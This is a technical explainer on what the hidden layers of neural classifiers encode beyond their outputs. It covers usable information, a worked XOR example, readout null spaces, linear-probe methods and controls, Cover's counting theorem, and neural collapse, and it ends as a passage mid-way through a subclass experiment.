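# What the Hidden Layers of a Neural Classifier Reveal That Its Output Does Not

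## How information can appear in a layer that the output never shows

A neural classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories. It may label a photograph "dog" or "cat", or give a customer review a score from one to five. Developers train it on examples already labeled with the right answer instead of writing the rules themselves. An automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs mostly match those labels. The trained classifier computes each output in many stages, and the people who use it normally see only the final one.

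Earlier layers often contain information that the final layer doesn't. A network trained only to tell animals from vehicles may still distinguish dogs from cats in its middle layers. This matters for privacy because some services run the first layers on a phone and send the intermediate numbers to a remote server, on the theory that those numbers reveal less than the photograph would. Song and Shmatikov (2019) showed in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* that they can still reveal a good deal. The extra information also matters for understanding how a network reaches its answers and judging whether a particular answer deserves trust.

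Researchers study the intermediate layers mainly with linear probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to the numbers at one layer, and with two-dimensional plots of those numbers. It is easy to read too much into both, in large part because the phrase "the information is in the layer" can mean at least two different things.

### The parts of a classifier

A neural classifier is usually a chain of layers. The input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and each layer turns the list it receives into a new one. To do this, the layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result, and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each number separately. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU (relu(a) = max(0, a)), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter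 of the 2016 textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, points out that a linear map followed by another linear map is itself a linear map, so without the nonlinear step a chain of layers could do no more than a single layer.

For each input, every unit in a layer produces one number. The list of these numbers is the layer's activation for that input, and it can be thought of as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A layer of 512 units, for example, gives every photograph a position in a 512-dimensional space. When people speak of directions, distances or clusters "in a layer", they mean in this space.

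The readout is a linear map from the last hidden layer to one score per class: z = Wh + b, where h is the last hidden layer's activation, W has one row of weights per class, and b is a list of constants. The scores z are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

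Training compares those probabilities only with the label that came with each example. The examples specify what the output should be but not what the layers in between should compute, which is why those layers are called "hidden". From here on, a latent variable means any property of the input that the network does not learn to output, such as the breed of the dog when the labels are only "dog" and "cat", or the time of day when someone took the picture. It is latent only because it is not in the labels, so it may still be obvious to a person looking at the photograph.

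### A layer cannot add information

In information theory, the mutual information between a latent property S and a layer's activation h is the number of bits by which learning h reduces uncertainty about S, for an ideal observer with unlimited time to calculate. By the data-processing inequality, if one layer's activation is a fixed function of the previous layer's, the mutual information with S can only stay the same or fall. The ideal observer could compute the later activation from the earlier one, so the earlier one must be at least as informative. Information about any property of the input therefore never increases from pixels through hidden layers to logits to predicted label.

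Any information about a dog's breed in the seventh layer was already in the pixels, so it seems wrong to say that a hidden layer "discovers" the breed. Alain and Bengio (2016) started from this puzzle in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. A detector that reports whether a picture of the savannah contains a lion outputs at most one bit, and the raw file already contains that bit. They illustrate this with a photograph of a lion next to an image file printed as rows of hexadecimal digits. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would help a person recognize the lion in time to escape.

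Information is also lost in only one direction, from a layer's input to its output. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, describe this loss in terms of stitching. An experimenter fits a map from one set of activations to another and checks whether it preserves the predictions. A map from a layer's input to its output always exists, because the layer itself is such a map. A map from the output back to the input probably fails, because layers generally merge some distinct inputs.

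### Usable information

A layer can change how hard it is to extract information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) used this idea to define usable information in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They start with the example of intercepted messages in an enemy's cipher. Shannon's ideal observer can learn as much about the enemy's plans from the encrypted text as from the plain text, because it has enough computation to decrypt the messages. For anyone with a real computer, the encrypted text is almost useless, and decrypting it creates usable information.

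The definition replaces the ideal observer with a restricted family of predictors, V. A predictor f in the family looks at an activation h and assigns a probability to each possible value of S. It then pays a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value, so that a confident mistake costs a lot. Two quantities follow:

- H_V(S | h) is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can reach when it has the activation.
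- H_V(S | ∅) is the lowest average penalty without the activation, when the predictor can do no better than quote the base rates.

The usable information is the difference I_V(h → S) = H_V(S | ∅) − H_V(S | h). If V contains every possible function, this equals Shannon's mutual information, and the data-processing inequality applies. If V is smaller, the inequality no longer applies, so a layer's computation can increase usable information. It can also reduce usable information without changing the mutual information, as encryption does.

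The most important family of predictors for hidden layers is the linear one. A linear predictor takes one weighted sum of the units per class and applies softmax, as the network's own readout does. Almudévar and Ortega note that if a representation encodes a property in a highly nonlinear form, it may have high total information about the property but little that is linearly usable. A claim such as "this layer contains the breed" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the family of predictors.

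Usable information also has a practical advantage over mutual information, which is notoriously hard to estimate for lists of hundreds of numbers. Xu and colleagues proved that, for a family of limited complexity and bounded penalties, the error in estimating usable information from N examples typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. This guarantee is weaker for a very flexible family, which can fit accidental patterns in the sample.

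### A worked case: exclusive or

Exclusive or (XOR) is the smallest example of a property that a layer can make easier to extract without adding information. Two inputs, x1 and x2, are each 0 or 1, and the answer is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. When plotted, the four possible inputs form the corners of a square, with the two whose answer is 1 at diagonally opposite corners and the two whose answer is 0 at the other two.

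No straight line separates (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1). Suppose some weighted sum w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b were positive at the first pair of corners and zero or negative at the second. Adding its values at the first pair gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0, while adding its values at the second gives w1 + w2 + 2b ≤ 0, which is a contradiction. Swapping the pairs leads to the same contradiction. A line can classify at most three of the four corners correctly.

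With two ReLU units between the inputs and the readout, h1 = relu(x1 + x2) and h2 = relu(x1 + x2 − 1), the readout can compute h1 − 2·h2. *Deep Feedforward Networks* works through this solution.

| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | Readout h1 − 2·h2 | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The match is exact, and it depends on the ReLU. Before the ReLU, the four inputs map to (0, −1), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). These points lie on a straight line, along which the correct answer goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, and a linear readout cannot produce that pattern. The ReLU moves only the first point, from (0, −1) to (0, 0), so the points no longer lie on one line and a linear readout can give the correct answers.

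If all four inputs are equally likely, the input carries 2 bits of information, including 1 bit about XOR. The hidden layer gives the same activation to (0,1) and (1,0), so it carries only 1.5 bits, but it keeps the full bit about XOR. Although total information falls, the linearly usable information about XOR rises from 0 bits at the input to 1 bit at the hidden layer.

The usable information is zero even though a line can classify three of the four corners correctly, because the best linear predictor on the raw inputs assigns one half everywhere. The textbook derives this for squared error, and it also holds for the logarithmic penalty. A linear predictor that moves away from one half to do better on three corners loses at least as much on the fourth. Accuracy can therefore be 75 per cent when usable information is zero, which is a reason to ask which measure an experimenter used.

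In their lecture slides *Multilayer Perceptrons*, Grosse and Ba also make XOR linearly separable, but they do it by hand, adding the product x1·x2 as a third input. On these four points, the hidden unit h2 equals that product, so it is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. h2 therefore encodes exactly whether both inputs are on, although the task doesn't require the network to report this and the output doesn't show it.

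A different network can produce the same outputs while its hidden layer holds different information. Its hidden units compute relu(x1 − x2) and relu(x2 − x1), and its readout adds them, which again gives 0, 1, 1, 0. This hidden layer merges (0,0) with (1,1) but keeps (0,1) and (1,0) apart, so it shows which input was on. The first network instead merges (0,1) with (1,0) and keeps (0,0) and (1,1) apart. Two classifiers can therefore agree on every input they will ever receive and still differ in what their hidden layers hold, which testing their outputs would not reveal.

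### What the readout throws away

In the first XOR network, the inputs (0,0) and (1,1) map to different points in the hidden layer, (0, 0) and (2, 1), but produce the same output. Moving from the first point to the second adds 2 to h1 and 1 to h2, so the readout h1 − 2·h2 changes by 2 − 2 = 0. Moving any distance in that direction leaves the output unchanged.

The null space of the weights W is the set of all directions n for which Wn = 0. Adding any multiple of such an n to h leaves the layer's output unchanged, because W(h + λn) + b = Wh + b. Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, note that a layer with K inputs and a smaller number M of outputs has a null space of dimension K − M, or more if some rows of W are redundant. As an illustration, they added heavy noise from a network's null space to an image. The noise visibly wrecked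 the image but did not change the network's output. This is the opposite of the better-known adversarial example, in which a change too small for a person to notice changes the network's answer.

Softmax also discards any constant added to every logit, because each exponential is multiplied by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits, and k logits have k − 1 independent differences. Beggas (2026), in *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification*, combines the two losses of information in one condition. If Π is the operation that subtracts the average logit from each logit, then two activations h and h + n produce identical probabilities whenever ΠWn = 0.

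If the last hidden layer has 512 units and there are 5 classes, the combined map ΠW has rank at most 4. The probabilities then depend on the activation's position along at most 4 directions, and the activation can move in the remaining 508 or more dimensions without changing them. In language models that answer multiple-choice questions, *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) finds at most 4 directions that affect the scores of four answer options, in spaces of 2,047 to 4,095 dimensions. A change in context can therefore move the activation far with little effect on the choice.

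The argument shows that the other 508 dimensions can hold information that the output never reflects, but a network may not store any there. Neural collapse tends to reduce such information, because late in training the last-layer activations with the same training label tend to shrink towards a single point. Experiments, including those on subclasses, are needed to find out how much survives.

The count also depends on having fewer classes than dimensions. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, consider an image classifier with 768 units in its last hidden layer and 1,000 classes. Its full list of logits can preserve the activation completely, and information is lost only afterwards, when someone reduces the list to one number. At any given activation, the highest probability, which is the usual measure of the network's confidence, responds to movement in one direction and,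 to a first approximation, barely changes with movement in the 767 directions perpendicular to it. The predicted label alone keeps even less information, at most about 2.3 bits when there are five classes.

Shin and Kim also give some evidence that the neglected part carries information about whether the network is right. They removed from each activation the 512 directions along which correctly classified training images vary most. They then compared what remained with the remainders of training images of the predicted class, and combined the resulting distance with the network's confidence. On their main measure, the combined score separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 test conditions. The gains were often small. For two versions of the same architecture, one with a worse confidence score than the other, they were 0.42 and 0.08 percentage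 points. The part they kept is not exactly the null space, so this is a related result more than a direct test.

Earlier layers also discard information, for the same reasons, and no later layer can separate inputs that one layer has merged. *The Geometry of Projection Heads* (2026) describes networks that discard information by design. These networks learn from unlabelled images and end in an extra block, the projection head. Training rewards the head for giving the same result when someone alters an image's colours, so the head has to destroy colour information. The paper argues that the layer before the head can still hold that information in linearly separable form, and that this is why practitioners remove the head before using the network for anything else.

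### How latent structure gets into a layer

So a property can be easy to extract from a hidden layer yet absent from the output. Such a property can get into the hidden layer in three quite different ways.

Information in a hidden layer may simply be left over from the input. Whether a photograph shows a night scene is close to a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses, so a layer is unlikely to lose it. A property can also become easier to extract without any learning. Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, whose weights were still random. The probes' error fell from 8 per cent on the input to 2 per cent deeper in the network, and most of the drop came at the first ReLU. A ReLU layer bends the space even when its weights are random, and with enough units it would also separate the corners of the XOR square. So a latent variable that someone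 can read from a trained layer may not be a result of the training, and the natural comparison is the same architecture with random weights.

A hidden layer may hold information that the output never shows because that information helps with the task. The shape of an ear is useful for telling animals from vehicles, and it also differs between breeds. Song and Shmatikov suggest that this overlap is unavoidable for some tasks, and that there may be no set of features that accurately gives the gender of a face without also revealing race or identity. They could still read race from a gender classifier trained only on faces of one race, so the network cannot have learned it by distinguishing races in its training data. The network may have learned general-purpose facial features, or the information may be left over from the pixels. The result fits both explanations about equally well, because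 they compared their results with guessing, which does not distinguish between the two.

They offer one more observation in favour of learning. A gender classifier trained on the faces of 500 people ended up less similar to its random starting state than one trained on the same number of images of only 50 people. They conjecture that more varied data forces a network to learn richer features than the labels require. This is plausible, but we cannot tell from the distance to the starting state which properties the new features encode.

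The network may also compute the latent variable as a step towards the answer. In the first XOR network, the unit h2 represents "both inputs are on", which the readout needs in order to subtract 2 in the right case. A classifier with broad labels might work the same way on a larger scale, detecting dogs, cats and horses separately and then pooling them into "animal". Once a layer has used this intermediate result, the network can discard it, and by the data-processing inequality no later layer can recover it. A property can therefore be easy to read in the middle of a network and gone by the end.

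## Training a linear probe at every layer

A linear probe measures how well a linear classifier can recover a chosen property from one layer of a network. It has the same form as the network's own readout, but the experimenter chooses both the layer and the labels. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once. The comparison is imperfect because a probe has its own weights to learn, which is the source of most disputes about probing.

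### The procedure

Suppose a network can tell animals from vehicles, and someone wants to know whether its layers also separate dogs from cats. They need a few thousand labelled photographs of dogs and cats, and then proceed as follows.

1. Freeze the network. Its weights stay fixed, and no error signal passes from the probe back into it. Otherwise, fitting the probe would teach the network the distinction that the probe is there to measure.
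2. Record the activations. Each photograph goes through the network once, and the experimenter saves the activation at every layer. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images a second through one large network but read about 6,000 a second from disk, so saving pays off when fitting takes many passes.
3. Flatten or pool. Many layers in image networks output a grid, with one number per channel at each position in the image. Flattening joins all of these into one long list. Pooling averages each channel over all positions and keeps one number per channel.
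4. Standardise. The experimenter subtracts each unit's mean and divides by its standard deviation, computing both from the probe's training examples alone. Without this, the penalty in the next step would bear hardest on units with small values, which need large weights to have any effect.
5. Fit one probe per layer by regularised logistic regression.
6. Test each probe on photographs that played no part in fitting it.
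7. Plot the held-out score against the layer. This plot is the depth profile.

The fitting step looks for the probe weights W and constants b that minimise

L(W, b) = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ) + λ‖W‖², with p(· | hᵢ) = softmax(Whᵢ + b).

Here hᵢ is the activation for example i, yᵢ is its label, and N is the number of training examples. The first term is the average penalty for giving the true label a low probability. The second term grows with the squared size of the weights. Its strength is set by λ, which the experimenter usually picks by trying several values on a separate validation set. The loss is convex, so fitting cannot get stuck in a local minimum worse than the best solution.

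The penalty for always predicting the base rates, minus the probe's average penalty on held-out examples, estimates the layer's linearly usable information about dogs and cats.

### What Alain and Bengio measured

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes to computer vision in 2016, and two groups in language research independently had the same idea that year. Alain and Bengio pointed out that a probe could predict any label, but in their experiments they probed only for the classes the networks were learning to output.

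Their smallest network had two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and it classified handwritten digits. They put a probe before and after every operation. After training, the probes' error fell at each step except for one small kink. Their larger case was ResNet-50, an image network built from 16 blocks, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They pooled each layer's output over positions, and the probes then had these errors on held-out images:

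| Blocks | Channels | Error after the first of these blocks | Error after the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 94% | 88% |
| 4–7 | 512 | 87% | 76% |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 77% | 51% |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 41% | 31% |

The probe on the input image had an error of 99 per cent, barely better than guessing among 1,000 classes. But if they pooled the image in the same way, that probe received only three numbers, the average red, green and blue values, so the result is weak evidence of how well a linear classifier could do with all the pixels.

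Deeper probes also had more channels, but this explains at most a small part of the trend. Of the 63-point fall in error between the first block and the last, 53 points came between blocks with the same number of channels. The error rose only once, by a single point, at the step from 512 to 1,024 channels.

They saw a similarly smooth trend in Inception v3, another large image network. Some of its layers have so many units that a single probe would take gigabytes, so they gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen units. This favoured layers with 4,000 units over a layer with 426,320, and they admitted they had found no fair solution.

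Training directly pushes only the last layer to be linearly separable, so the objective does not directly require this steady improvement. Alain and Bengio found the pattern surprising and left it unexplained. They also showed that comparing probes across layers can reveal a fault that the training loss does not. They built a 128-layer network, far too deep to train normally, and added a connection that skipped the first half. The network then learned to classify digits, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the skipped half.

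### Choices that change the answer

The most important choice is which label the probe predicts. If accuracy rises from layer to layer for the training classes, we can't infer how it changes for dog breeds or the time of day, because the network isn't directly trained to make those easier to read. Some properties also suit a linear probe better than others. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) found that a linear probe on a language model identified each word's part of speech with 97.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 97.3 per cent for a small neural network. In finding which other word each word depends on grammatically, a comparably simple probe reached 89.0 per cent, and a network with two hidden layers reached 93.9 per cent.

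Pooling discards position. If a channel responds to a pointed ear, its average over the image still shows that there is an ear, but not where. A probe for an object's location could therefore fail after pooling and succeed on the flattened layer. But flattening gives the probe many more weights to fit. The output of ResNet-50's last block, for example, is a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 channels, or 100,352 numbers per image.

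The right score depends on how common each label is. If 50 of 1,000 photographs show night scenes, a probe that has learned nothing and always answers "day" is 95 per cent accurate. Its AUC is only 0.5, the same as guessing, because it gives every photograph the same score and so cannot rank night scenes above day scenes. AUC can also make a probe look better than it is. A probe that catches 45 of the night scenes and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 day scenes could have an AUC above 0.9, yet about two-thirds of the photographs it flags would be day scenes. For rare properties, it makes sense to report both AUC and the error rates at a stated threshold.

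Sample size and regularisation matter because they limit how much a probe can memorise, which also depends on the width of the layer.

### Why a wide layer can fit any labels

Take p points in N dimensions and mark each one A or B at random. There are 2^p ways to do this. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the number of these labellings that a flat boundary through the origin can separate:

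C(p, N) = 2 × [C(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)].

The formula applies to points in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. The derivation adds one point at a time. Each separable labelling of the old points extends to at least one separable labelling that includes the new point. It extends to two if a separating boundary can pass through the new point, because a tiny shift of the boundary then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(p, N−1) labellings extend to two. Hence C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1), and repeating the step gives the sum.

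A probe's constant term adds one dimension because the boundary no longer has to pass through the origin. The four corners of the XOR square therefore count as four points in three dimensions, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. The two exceptions are XOR and its reverse.

With N = 512 dimensions, a linear probe can separate every possible labelling of 512 examples. It can still separate about 99 per cent of the labellings of 950 examples, exactly half for 1,024, and only about 1 per cent for 1,100. *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (Cover, 1965) calls the threshold of 2N examples the separating capacity. The drop around this threshold gets steeper as N grows, and *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) describes it as a step in the limit.

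Layer width is only a rough guide to this capacity, because real activations tend to occupy far fewer dimensions than a layer has units. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) extended the count to such data in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*. They split the data into components and found that the capacity is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any component spans. If all the activations of a 2,048-unit layer lay in one 50-dimensional subspace, the capacity would typically be 100 examples instead of 4,096.

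When there are few examples compared with dimensions, a probe's perfect score on its training data is not evidence of anything. Testing on held-out data helps a great deal, because a probe can't predict random labels for new photographs better than chance. It helps less when the training and test sets have something in common. If the same people appear in both, for example, a probe can memorise a label for each person and score well on new photographs of them. Regularisation may not prevent this, and detecting it requires a control.

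### Baselines and random labels

The simplest control fits the same probe to the raw input, to check whether the property was already easy to read before the network did anything. This matters for handwritten digits, because a linear probe on the pixels already gets about 92 per cent right. In language research, the equivalent baseline represents each word by a fixed list of numbers, regardless of the rest of the sentence. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) compared such a baseline with BERT, a language model whose activation for a word depends on its context. They estimated that BERT carried more information about parts of speech than the baseline in only five of eleven languages. Most words have a usual part of speech, so a probe can do well by recognising the word.

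The untrained baseline is a probe fitted to the same architecture with random weights, so that training isn't credited with what the architecture does on its own. Hewitt and Liang tested such a baseline for ELMo, an earlier language model, by putting random layers on top of its trained word vectors. A linear probe on these layers identified parts of speech with 96.3 per cent accuracy, against 97.2 per cent on ELMo's first trained layer. *Random Embeddings and Linear Regression can Predict Protein Function* (2021) attributes the strength of such baselines to Cover's theorem. The theorem can only be part of the explanation, because it concerns fitting a given set of points, not predicting new ones. An untrained layer also has to keep similar inputs fairly close together, or its probe would fail on held-out examples.

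A control task tests the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Run" might always count as an adjective, for example. The labels have no linguistic pattern, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Because most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, a probe that memorises will pass the held-out test too. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's first layer, they found:

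| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes perform almost equally well on real labels, but the large ones memorise random labels far better, and even the linear probe memorises a good deal. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced accuracy, which suggests that the larger probe had more capacity than it needed. Stronger weight penalties and fewer training sentences could also raise selectivity on this task. Dropout, a popular method that switches off random units during training, did not reliably raise it, and lowered it from 4.2 to 3.4 in the probe with two hidden layers.

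Selectivity can also change how we interpret a comparison between layers. The linear probe's accuracy on ELMo's second layer was 96.6 per cent, slightly lower than on the first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe uses word identity, which is easier to read from the first layer, so that layer's slightly higher accuracy may not mean that it represents parts of speech better.

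The random labels have to follow whatever the probe might exploit. For faces, that could mean one random label per person. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into a language model will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. One control therefore assigns a random label to each position, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average AUC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

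High selectivity seems to be weaker evidence that a representation encodes a property than *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes it to be. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe had a selectivity of 20.6 even on the untrained layers. Low selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts a language model with the question. It reached 74.48 per cent on random labels, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random labels is due to the probe alone, because the language model may itself make arbitrary labels easier to learn.

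### Counting the effort a probe needs

Control tasks show that two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of memorising. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, directly measure the effort needed to reach that accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, a label to which it gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is one bit when p is one half and almost zero when p is close to 1. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total must include the bits needed to get one to him.

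In the online version, Alice never sends the probe. She sends the first 0.1 per cent of the labels with no compression, and both of them train the same probe on those labels. She uses that probe to compress the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on until all the labels have gone across. With K possible labels and blocks ending at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the cost is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels from t_i + 1 to t_{i+1} | their activations),

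where p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i examples, and the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1. A property with a simple pattern is cheap to send, because the probe learns it from the first few blocks. Random labels stay expensive for much longer. Voita and Titov also use a variational version, which charges explicitly for the probe's weights and lets imprecise weights cost less. The two versions gave similar results.

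They tested this on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's control task and a large probe. On the word vectors below ELMo's first layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real part-of-speech labels, at 96.3 against 93.7 per cent. Codelength gave the more sensible result, since it was shorter for the real labels, at 173 kilobits against 302 for the random ones. The gap was wider on the first layer, at 96 against 515. Across ten probes of different sizes and depths, accuracy on the word vectors was higher for the random labels in eight cases, but codelength was never shorter for them.

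Codelength also separates trained layers from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. In one part-of-speech comparison, the untrained layer was only 2.1 percentage points less accurate but needed about 50 per cent more bits. The main drawback of codelength is that it grows with the number of labels, so raw codelengths are comparable only on the same dataset.

### Should a probe be simple or strong?

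Hewitt and Liang worry that a powerful probe may learn the task for itself instead of revealing what the layer encodes. Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction. In their view, the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between a property T and an activation R. For any probe q,

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property without the activation, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's average penalty. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound, and the one with the smallest penalty gives the tightest. On this view the experimenter should always use the best probe available, however complex it is. Pimentel and colleagues also ask why anyone should penalise memorising, which is a large part of knowing a language. The ideal solution to a control task is just a lookup table, they note, and choosing probes for selectivity means preferring probes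 that are bad at building one.

The two sides also interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their larger probe often mistook singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company's name, for plurals. They suspected that it was combining separate cues for plurals and for names into a distinction that the layer itself did not encode. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe still makes fewer errors overall, and so gives a less misleading picture of what is in the layer.

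They accept an awkward consequence of their argument. If no two sentences produce the same activations, a perfect probe could reconstruct each sentence from its activations, so the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. This is known before anyone fits a probe, so the remaining question of interest is how easy the information is to extract. They leave ease of extraction undefined, although they mention the definition of usable information as a possible exception.

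I(T; R) is the right quantity to estimate when the question is whether any trace of a property survives. This matters when judging a privacy risk, for instance, because an attacker has no reason to use a weak probe. A linear probe is better for learning what a layer has made easy to read, because a strong probe may perform computation that the layer did not. Alain and Bengio were cautious about multi-layer probes for a more practical reason, since the loss of such a probe is no longer convex.

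### Following confusions across layers and epochs

A single accuracy figure hides which classes a probe mixes up. Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026), in *The Confusion is Real*, keep this detail with a method they call GRAPHIC. They fit a linear probe to a layer and record its confusion matrix, a table showing how often it takes each class for each other class. They then draw the table as a network of arrows between classes, look for groups that the probe often confuses, and repeat this for several layers throughout training. The probe's loss is

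L = λ × CE(true label) + (1 − λ) × CE(network's predicted label),

where CE is the usual logarithmic penalty, and λ here sets the mix of labels instead of the strength of regularisation. With λ = 1 the probe measures how separable the true classes are. With λ = 0 it learns to imitate the network's own answers, mistakes included, and its errors follow the network's progress more closely.

They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and fitted probes at four depths every five epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images). After one epoch, the last-layer probe put images of all kinds into a few classes, mainly "computer keyboard", "sea" and "possum". Changing the order of the training images changed which classes these were, even with the same starting weights. By epoch 26 the probe mostly confused people with other people and trees with other trees,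 and by the end of training these groups of confused classes were smaller and more distinct. The groups matched the dataset's 20 official superclasses only weakly. A split between natural and man-made things was already fairly clear after the first epoch, though the unequal sizes of the two groups partly explain this. The general pattern held when they changed the probes' random seeds, and a weight penalty made little difference.

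Separability can fall during training. In a vision transformer, a different type of image network, the early layers became better at separating the true classes and then got worse, while the later layers kept improving. The same happened in versions with 4, 8 and 12 layers and on a second dataset. A depth profile taken at the end of training would not show that the early layers had once separated the classes better.

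The method also revealed a confusion between classes that was only faint in the last layer. In the second of the four ResNet-50 layers probed, the probe often misclassified flatfish as men, but not the reverse, because many of the flatfish photographs show an angler holding up his catch.

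## Subclasses that reappear in networks trained only on broad classes

When a network is trained only on broad classes, or superclasses, its layers may still separate the finer categories inside them, even though the training labels don't distinguish these subclasses. This separation may not survive in the last hidden layer, because long training tends to pull all examples with the same label together.

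### Neural collapse

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three types of image network on seven datasets, and kept training them after they had almost stopped making errors on the training images. They found that in this late phase the last-layer activations settled into a simple pattern, which they named neural collapse.

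The part of the pattern known as NC1 is that activations with the same label shrink towards their average. Write μ_c for the average activation of class c, μ_G for the average over all classes, and C for the number of classes. The spread within classes, Σ_W, is the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over the training examples. The spread between classes, Σ_B, is the average of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ over the classes. NC1 means that Σ_W → 0 as training continues. Researchers often track it with one number that compares the two spreads:

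NC1 = (1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†),

where Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries and † is the pseudo-inverse, which plays the role of division.

In NC2, the class averages end up equally far from the overall average and at equal angles to one another, with those angles as wide as possible. The averages of three classes form an equilateral triangle, and those of four form a regular tetrahedron. Papyan and colleagues also found that the readout's weights line up with the class averages, so the network in effect picks the class whose average is nearest.

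If a network trained only on the labels "animal" and "vehicle" maps every animal to the same point, dogs and cats share that point and no probe can distinguish them.

Real networks only approach this limit, however, and a probe can separate subclasses even when very little spread remains. If two subclasses are 0.01 apart and each is 0.001 wide, a flat boundary separates them as easily as if every distance were a thousand times larger, provided the experimenter standardises the activations first.

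The usual measure of NC1 also leaves out variation in most directions. The differences between C class averages span at most C − 1 directions, and the pseudo-inverse of Σ_B is zero in all the others. The measure can therefore reach zero while activations with the same label still differ in those other directions, which don't affect the readout once its weights have lined up with the class averages. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes something similar in a model trained to match pictures of organisms with their species names. Differences within a species remained in directions perpendicular to the differences between species. However, this training was not ordinary classification, and the paper attributes the lack of collapse to that difference.

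On hard tasks, collapse may be slight. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that in the original measurements, the ratio of variance within classes to variance between them was about 0.0001 for handwritten digits but above 1 for a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) also found a large spread within classes after training with the standard loss. So the puzzle is greatest for small, easy datasets that a network can fit perfectly.

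### Ten classes from five labels

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested such a case in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They merged the classes in pairs by their position in the dataset's list, so that airplanes shared a label with dogs, and deer with trucks. They then trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on the five merged labels and confirmed that both NC1 and NC2 occurred.

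For every pair of original classes i and j, they calculated the average squared distance between the last-layer activations of an image from i and an image from j. If collapse were complete, an airplane image would be as close to a dog image as to another airplane image. It would be close only to other airplane images if the labels had no effect.

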